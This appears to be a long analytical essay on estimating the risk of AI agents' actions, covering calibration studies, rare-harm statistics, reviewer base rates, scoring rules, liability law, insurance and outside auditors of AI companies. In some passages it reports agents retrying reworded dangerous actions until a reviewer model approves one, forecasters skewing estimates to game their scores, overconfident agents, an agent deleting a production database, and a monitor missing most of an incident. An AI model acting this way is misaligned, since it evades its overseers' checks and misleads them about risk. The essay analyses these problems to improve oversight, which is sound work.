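Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points. With GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell about equally for working and broken fixes, so the model got no better at ranking working fixes above broken ones. A simple statistical correction made that model's ordinary estimates nearly perfectly calibrated, but the corrected estimates must mostly have been close to 35%, because the model could barely tell working fixes from broken ones. With the other two models, confidence fell more for broken fixes, although 100 tasks were too few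 to rule out chance.

All three models also ranked the tasks slightly better before work began than after seeing the finished fix. These differences could be due to chance too, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix reassures the reviewer. Mythos 5 likewise gave its best answers about risk early in its task.

Newer models are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing command-line tasks before starting them. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

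Training can help make an agent's estimates more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a small model that was rewarded when its stated confidence matched the outcome. The model learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. An agent trained this way might learn that tidying a legal archive is risky without noticing that its current attempt is going wrong.

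Models can also misjudge the benefit of an action. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave models a web search tool for answering factual questions. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 both without searching and when it decided for itself whether to search. It would have scored 0.94 if it had searched only where searching turned out to help. Classifiers trained on the internal states of open models were generally better than the models' own answers at predicting whether a model needed help, but they did not reliably predict whether the search would help.

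These four studies measure success or usefulness, not harm. An agent that overestimates its success probably underestimates the damage from failed attempts, but an agent can also harm a stranger while completing its task. A good record of forecasting real-world events such as elections would not show that a model can tell a 0.2% risk from a 3% one, unless the test included many events that rare.

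### Rare harm

If each action has a probability *p* of causing harm, the chance that *n* independent actions are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* harmless actions an operator can be 95% confident that the probability of harm is below about 3/*n*. In the file example, showing that the probability is below the 0.75% threshold takes 400 deletions without a loss, or about 630 deletions in total if one of them causes a loss. Showing that it is below one in a million takes three million harmless actions.

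Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can overstate the frequency of a side effect that nobody has seen. After an agent makes 30 harmless deletions, its operator can conclude only that the risk of harm is below about 10%, even if the true risk is 0.01%. A high limit reflects how little the operator knows and is not evidence that the agent is dangerous.

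*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. If an operator hears about only half of the lost files, it needs 800 deletions without a reported loss instead of 400. If it hears about one in 20, it needs 8,000. Military investigators who miss civilian deaths have the same problem. The deletions must also be independent and resemble real use, so deleting 400 copies of the same test folder would provide little evidence.

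Harm that takes several steps is harder still to rule out. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, where an agent has failed each step in all ten of its test runs. Suppose an evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. The test results support this claim for at least 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress. Software agents often keep their progress, since a password found on one attempt still works on the next. The calculation also assumes that the agent is no better at any step in real use than in the test, which the test cannot show.

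Some methods get more out of a limited number of tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each test question was to produce a bad response, instead of only counting bad responses. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of questions grew. The paper used this trend to forecast behaviour such as helping with dangerous chemistry across up to 1,000 times as many questions as were tested. Unlike the rule of three, the forecast assumes that the trend continues.

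*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a method for deciding when to stop testing. The developer keeps a running upper limit on the chance of a failure unlike any seen so far, and stops once the limit is low enough. The limit accounts for repeated checks, so looking at the results often does not make a premature stop more likely than planned.

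### Base rates

A reviewer with known error rates can still perform very differently in another setting. Anthropic reported that auto mode misses 17% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. The table shows how a reviewer with those rates would handle 10,000 actions.

| Dangerous actions | Stopped | Missed | False alarms | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
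| 10 | 8 | 2 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |
| 5,000 | 4,150 | 850 | 20 | 99.5% |

On a benchmark where half of the actions are dangerous, almost all of this reviewer's blocks would be correct, but in real work with ten dangerous actions in 10,000, five out of six blocks would be mistakes. A user who saw mostly mistaken blocks might start overriding all of them.

The reviewer could still be well worth having. It raises about five false alarms for each dangerous action it stops, but a false alarm might waste only a minute, while a dangerous action might delete a database. Overall accuracy would hide this benefit, because a reviewer that never blocked anything would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.6% for this one.

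### Choosing the best-looking option

An agent usually compares several plans and proposes the one that looks best. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that a plan chosen this way is, on average, worse than its estimate, even if the individual estimates are unbiased. This is because a plan is more likely to rank first if its value is overestimated.

Suppose an agent estimates the value of ten ways to save storage, all of which are worth nothing. Its estimates are right on average, with independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 dollars. On average, the option with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 154 dollars. With three options, it would appear to be worth about 85 dollars. Likewise, the safest-looking of ten equally dangerous plans will, on average, seem safer than it is.

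The effect is smaller when some options are much better than others, because the agent then usually picks the option that is actually best. It is also smaller when the estimates share the same error. If the agent wrongly thinks the whole archive is unused, it overrates every plan for deleting part of it, and choosing among the plans adds little to that error but does not remove it.

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what the decision-maker expected beforehand. If the true values of plans vary as much as the errors do, each estimate should move halfway towards the average for such plans. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. Records of similar actions could supply them for routine work, but not for unusual plans. Alternatively, someone who took no part in choosing the plan could estimate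 its value again. If the new errors are independent of the old ones, the new estimate will not have the bias that selection introduced.

Repeated requests create a similar problem for reviewers. If a reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions and its misses are independent, an agent that proposes three versions of the same dangerous action has a 43% chance of getting one through. The true figure should be lower, because a real reviewer would probably give similar answers to similar requests. An agent can do this without intending to deceive, since looking for an alternative after a refusal is normal behaviour. Limits on refusals, such as auto mode's limit of three in a row, therefore also limit how many tries the agent gets at having a dangerous action approved by mistake.

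### What refused actions would have done

An operator can see what happened after the actions it allowed, but usually not what would have happened after those it refused. If a reviewer stops an email to a customer, nobody learns whether the customer would have minded. A reviewer that refuses too much can therefore look excellent, because there is usually no outcome to show that a refusal was unnecessary.

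This also weakens scoring rules. If refused actions are not scored, an estimator can protect its score by exaggerating the risk of any action it is unsure about. A forecaster can also gain by steering the choice between two plans. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example in which one plan has a 50% chance of success and the other has 25%. An honest forecast leads the operator to choose the better plan, and the forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). If the forecaster instead says the better plan has only a 20% chance, the operator chooses the worse one, and the forecaster's expected score improves to 0.19 because the worse plan's outcome is easier to predict.

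Chen and colleagues proved that, in a market where several experts make forecasts, a strictly proper rule must give every action some chance of going ahead. The decision-maker picks actions partly at random and divides each score by the probability of the action chosen. The researchers compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare evenly only if the assistant might mark any question and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

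For harmful actions, this remedy means sometimes doing what the forecast advises against. Suppose a reviewer refuses 1,000 deletions a year, each with a 3% chance of losing a file worth 40,000 dollars. Letting a random 1% go ahead would mean ten deletions, with an expected loss of 12,000 dollars to save 3,000. There is a 74% chance that all ten would be harmless, and that result would show only that the risk was below about 26%. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) notes that small probabilities of choosing an action make forecasters' rewards highly variable and worst-case losses large.

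The ethical objection to randomising is stronger. Medical researchers assign treatments at random only when experts are uncertain which treatment is better (clinical equipoise), and usually with patients' consent. Here the reviewer already thinks the action is too dangerous, and the customers who would lose their files have not consented. An operator could fairly randomise only where the harm would be small or reversible and would fall on the operator itself.

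The operator can sometimes check a harm estimate without risking the harm. If a deletion is refused, the folder still exists, so the operator can check a year later whether anyone has opened it. The operator could also ask a records manager to judge a sample of folders and score the agent on how well it predicted those judgments, much as Wang and Pfeiffer propose scoring forecasts against a related signal instead of the outcome. However, an agent scored this way would also learn to predict the manager's mistakes.

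Hudson proposes scoring two forecasters by how much more accurate each is than the other. Steering the operator towards a predictable plan would make both equally more accurate, so neither would score higher. But the proof assumes that both know the true probabilities, and two copies of one model might share an error that neither would expose.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, tested a more direct method. They wanted to predict what would happen if software refused an agent's riskiest commands and let it try something else. Their records came from an agent that had been free to run every command, so the records did not show what it would do after a refusal. The researchers restored saved copies of the agent's isolated computer from each point where a rule would have refused a command, and let the agent continue after the refusal. With the 7,200 recorded sessions alone, they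 could not determine whether either of two refusal rules was acceptable. The reruns allowed them to decide for both rules, using half as many calls to the agent as a live test would have needed.

In this test of harm forecasts, the predicted rates came within 1.5 percentage points of the rates in live runs. But the test defined harm as breaking a policy on an isolated computer, and the method cannot recreate a stranger's reaction to an email. An error of 1.5 points would also be twice the 0.75% threshold in the file example. Zhao and colleagues advise operators to record when each harm occurred, because they can't tell whether a refusal would have come in time from knowing only that a session ended badly.

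### Combining several estimates

An operator with several imperfect estimators needs a rule for combining their estimates. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses people who all want what is best for everyone but judge an action's value with some error. The table applies the paper's assumptions to five estimators judging a harmful action with a true value of −1 and a useful action with a true value of +1. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

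| Rule | Harmful action goes ahead | Useful action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One estimator decides | 16% | 84% |
| Any of the five can approve | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| A majority must approve | 3% | 97% |
| The average estimate must be positive | 1% | 99% |
| Any of the five can veto | 0.01% | 42% |

In the unilateralist's curse, any one of several parties can act alone, so the most optimistic one decides. The more parties there are, the more optimistic that one is likely to be. This happens when a user takes a refused task to one AI agent after another until one agrees. It also happens when the agents of five companies have each found the same confidential document, and publication by any one of them would make it public. If any party can veto the action, the most pessimistic one decides instead. A veto makes sense where a harmful action would be much worse than a missed opportunity.

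Averaging does well on both counts, but only if the errors are largely independent. If the correlation between each pair of errors were 0.6, the average of five estimates would let the harmful action through 11% of the time, not much better than a single estimator. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict whether agents would succeed at each task. Before any work began, all three models agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the models instead looked for bugs in the finished fixes, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right in 38% of those. Taking the lower of the estimates made before and after the work also improved calibration for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, as expected when nearly all the estimates are too high.

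Parties who cannot consult each other can still reduce the unilateralist's curse by being more cautious. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, where good and bad actions are equally common, someone who could act alone should require an estimated value of at least 0.54 if one other person could also act, and at least 1 if three others could. An AI agent would need a rough count of the others in its position, and copies of a widely used model could easily underestimate that number.

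Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if people had deferred to the group, because dissidents and whistleblowers have often been right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this concession against their principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful dissent more than failed dissent, and that the curse may have offset too much deference to authority. Neither side can settle this without a record of the actions that people decided against.

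None of these rules corrects for an interest that all the estimators share, a problem that also arises when reviewer models all follow one operator's policy. Bostrom and colleagues raise the possibility of giving a vote to everyone an action affects, not only those able to take it. A company cannot poll its customers before every deletion, so someone would have to judge the risk on their behalf.

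## Auditors, insurers and courts as outside estimators

Customers cannot have a say in each file an agent deletes, but they may be able to sue the operator afterwards. Courts, insurers and auditors seldom see an agent's action before it runs, so they influence harm estimates indirectly. Courts decide who pays for a bad estimate, insurers price an operator's risks, and auditors check a company's account of its own safety.

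### Who should compare the costs

In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) proposed that the loss from an accident should fall on whichever party was best placed to compare the cost of such accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. A court that uses this test has to decide only who should have made the comparison, not whether the accident was worth preventing.

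Under the rule of negligence, the court itself weighs the risk of harm against the burden of preventing it. The American judge Learned Hand stated the rule as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*. Under strict liability, the party that caused the harm pays even if it was careful.

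Suppose an agent wants to delete an old folder, and there is a 1% chance that a customer will lose 40,000 dollars. The operator could spend 100 dollars of staff time asking a records manager who would know for certain. The expected loss, *P* × *L*, is 400 dollars, so an operator that doesn't ask is negligent and must pay for any loss. If asking took 500 dollars of staff time, the operator could skip it without being negligent, and the customer would bear the loss. An operator under strict liability would make the same choices, because it would spend 100 dollars, but not 500, to avoid an expected bill of 400.

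The two rules therefore lead to the same precautions when everyone estimates correctly, but can diverge when someone is wrong. If the operator knows that the risk is 1% but the court accepts the agent's logged estimate of 0.2%, *P* × *L* falls to 80 dollars and the court finds no negligence. An operator that expects this will not bother to ask. Strict liability avoids the problem because the court needs to know only that the deletion caused the loss and how large the loss was.

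But strict liability relies on the operator's own estimate. An operator that believes the 0.2% figure will skip the question and go on paying for lost files until it notices the pattern. A court that had seen records from many operators might make a more accurate estimate, and other operators would learn from a finding of negligence that they should start asking. Which rule works better depends partly on whether operators or courts estimate the harm better.

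Courts that apply negligence law tend to examine how carefully someone acted, not whether the action was worth taking. A careful operator may therefore still delete files when its customers' expected losses exceed what it saves, unless it has to pay for those losses.

Customers can sometimes prevent a loss too. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) treat accidents that only the injurer can prevent separately from those that the victim can also prevent. A customer who is sure of full compensation has less reason to keep a copy of an important contract. Strict liability in Hirschoff and Calabresi's sense can fall on the victim, so if only the customer knew that the contract mattered and could easily have copied it, the customer should bear the loss. A stranger whose details leak from the operator's database could not have prevented the leak.

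*The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises a more sceptical argument by the economist Mario Rizzo. He thinks courts cannot measure social costs well enough to make accidents efficient, and prefers strict liability because it spares them from trying. He thinks courts should not have to decide who could have avoided an accident more cheaply. His objection therefore also applies to Hirschoff and Calabresi's test, since a court has to know something about each party's costs before it can say who was best placed to compare them.

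### When an agent does the damage

An agent's mistake usually involves several companies, which Kolt calls the "many hands problem". Kolt warns that borrowing the law on human agents could reduce operators' liability when they supervise less, as applying the rule on parent companies would. Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. The ability to prevent harm would be judged by access to information, such as safety tests, and by the ability to change the agent.

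The answer probably depends on the kind of mistake. An operator is better placed than a developer to know what its files are worth, and it can keep backups. The developer is more likely to notice that a model tends to mistake real systems for simulated ones, and only the developer can retrain it. In the PocketOS deletion, the party best placed to prevent the harm may have been the cloud provider, Railway, which could delay deletions for all its customers with one change.

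Kolt finds other parts of agency law more useful. A principal can be liable for carelessly selecting, training or supervising an agent, and a similar rule could cover an operator that gives a poorly tested agent access to a live database. But this liability normally covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits such unpredictable systems. In Hand's formula, a harm that no reasonable operator would foresee has a *P* of almost zero, so the operator doesn't need to take precautions against it.

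A higher standard of care for specialised agents could also backfire. Kolt suggests that if courts imposed one, companies such as OpenAI and Google might avoid building agents for medicine or law. Smaller companies with less money for testing might build those agents instead.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, but EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that treat software, including AI, as a product. Under these rules, victims do not have to prove negligence, and courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it too hard to prove one.

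The European rules cover people who lose private data but not businesses that lose data they use for work, so they would not have helped the car rental companies that used PocketOS. The rules still require a defect, so a court has to judge how safe the product should have been. American courts often do this by weighing the costs and benefits of a design. *Differentiating Strict Products Liability's Cost-Benefit Analysis from Negligence* (Rothstein and Coleman, 2022) examines how this differs from the weighing in a negligence case. Under "strict" product liability, courts may end up doing some of the estimating that strict liability was supposed to leave to the company.

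### When the threat of a lawsuit is too weak

In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell set out when society should rely on liability and when it should regulate in advance. Liability works well when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does. For example, a regulator that required a records check before every deletion would waste money checking folders that the operator knew were empty.

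Regulation has the advantage over liability when a company could not pay for the harm it might do. Suppose an operator with assets of 1 million dollars runs a 1% risk of a leak that would cause people 10 million dollars of harm. The expected harm is 100,000 dollars, but the operator expects to pay at most 10,000, because it can lose no more than it owns. It would therefore refuse a 50,000-dollar precaution that removed the risk.

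Regulation also has the advantage when injurers can escape being sued. If only one in ten customers who lose a file finds out why and sues, the operator's expected bill for the deletion above falls from 400 dollars to 40, so the operator saves money by not asking the records manager. Leaks are probably the worst case, because their victims are the least likely to find out.

Shavell expected liability and regulation to work best together, and some of his conditions favour liability for agents while others favour regulation. Operators know their own files better than any regulator could, which favours liability, but many operators are small and much of the harm is hard to trace. Kolt describes proposals for identifiers that would show when an agent was involved in an activity, and for logs of what it did. A regulator could require both without estimating the harm of any action. This would make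 lawsuits more likely to succeed, and so give operators more reason to estimate the harm properly themselves.

### What insurers can estimate

Liability insurance makes it more likely that an operator can pay, and it brings in an estimator with an unusual incentive to be accurate. An insurer loses money on claims if it underestimates a risk and loses customers to competitors if it overestimates it. If an operator makes 1,000 deletions a year like the one above, the insurer expects to pay 400,000 dollars in claims. Asking the records manager every time would cost 100,000 dollars in staff time and prevent nearly all of those claims, so the insurer could offer a large discount to operators that ask.

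Without such a discount, insurance can make operators more careless, because the insurer pays for their mistakes. Insurers usually respond by leaving part of each loss with the customer or by refusing claims when the customer has ignored agreed precautions. They also consider only harm for which their customer could be held liable. If nine in ten victims never sue, the premium will not account for the harm to them.

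Agents pose a further difficulty for insurers because many operators use the same model. Suppose each of 1,000 policyholders has a 1% chance each year of making a $1 million claim. If the risks are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the claims come from one fault in a shared model, the expected payout is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion.

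Some insurers have tried to avoid the risk. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were seeking regulators' permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them yet. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional general liability clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. An exclusion is itself a rough estimate, because the insurer has judged that it cannot price the risk well enough to sell cover.

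Others are selling specialised cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched in July 2025, combines a written standard for agents with testing and insurance. An insurer that pays the claims has a reason to want accurate tests, which an auditor working for a fee may not have.

### An experiment with hired auditors

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factory pollution. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Plants chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment there with the state's environmental regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

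Gujarat already had rules to keep auditors honest. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, could audit at most 15 plants a year, and could lose their certification for false reports. No audit firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. But in the comparison group, plants that reported their fees paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was usually less than a proper audit would have cost. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some measurements.

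The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. In each region, the researchers randomly chose half the plants for a new system with four parts:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Technical staff from another organisation made unannounced visits to repeat a sample of the readings. Each reading had a 20% chance of a repeat.
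- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeats.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a very low figure. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more accurately under the new one, so auditors evidently could measure pollution accurately but had little reason to under the old system.

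Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an honest report put these plants at the greatest risk.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have weaker, non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped in its own right. The random checks were probably important too, because an auditor who invented ten readings would have had an 89% chance of a repeat visit for at least one. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries. Pollution at a given pipe is also much easier to measure again than the danger posed by an AI model.

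### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies began giving outside evaluators much more access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, an evaluator also investigating the Mythos 5 incident. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

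The first large result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

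METR, which is funded by donations, took no payment for this work apart from free use of Anthropic's models. That avoids the most obvious conflict of interest in the Gujarat system, but Anthropic still chose its evaluator and could choose another next year. An evaluator that wants to keep its access may hesitate to criticise. METR's case provides some evidence against this. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* publicly found that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic later gave METR more access.

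More seriously, nobody else can check METR's work. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason to withhold the report from the public but not from Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. In Gujarat, a second team could visit the same factory and repeat the reading. The nearest equivalent here would be a second evaluator, chosen by someone other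 than Anthropic, who could see the same evidence under the same duty of confidentiality.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outsiders "employee-like" access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit laboratory Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff will have six weeks of access to a handful of models, selected safety tests and many records of earlier runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish its requests and any refusals.

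The table compares the two Gujarat systems with the terms for METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI.

| | Old Gujarat system | New Gujarat system | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | No fee; Anthropic provides free tokens | No fee; OpenAI covers computing |
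| Who receives the full report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | METR and Anthropic | Transluce, OpenAI and a committee of its foundation's board |
| What the company can remove from the published version | Not applicable | Not applicable | Non-public information | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |

Transluce can take complaints to the board committee, which will receive the unredacted findings. But the committee belongs to the foundation connected with OpenAI, so it is less of an outsider than Gujarat's regulator was.

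Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control, according to its report *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

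Outsiders often learn what to look for by talking to staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

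Unlike the others, Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to independently assess a company that might buy it.

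In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that produced false readings in Gujarat. The companies could avoid this by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

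Honest reports made Gujarat's factories cleaner because a regulator could fine the factories or shut them down. None of the embedded assessors can stop a company from training or using a model, but they can still create pressure. NPR reports that METR's findings at Anthropic led some people to call for new regulation, and the British committee's letters are another example of such pressure.

### Judging companies and single actions

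Embedded assessors deliberately study training and company procedures as well as models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents such as an attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problems began much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and its response to warnings as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it offers such assessments. However, the point about monitoring fits the Mythos 5 incident, where the monitor missed nearly everything.

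Outside audits can improve the figures that other estimators use. OpenAI, for instance, has provisionally agreed to let METR test one of its monitors. Suppose a developer says that its reviewer model misses 5% of dangerous actions, but an auditor finds that it misses 20%. An operator whose agents attempt ten dangerous deletions a year should expect two to get through each year, instead of one every two years. If each deletion costs $40,000, the operator's expected loss rises from $20,000 a year to $80,000. An insurer could raise the premium, and a court could ask why an operator that had read the audit took no further precautions.

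The audit would not identify the ten dangerous deletions. An auditor who reports in January cannot know that a folder the agent finds in June belongs to the legal department, so the agent, the operator or a reviewer model still has to estimate the harm of deleting it.
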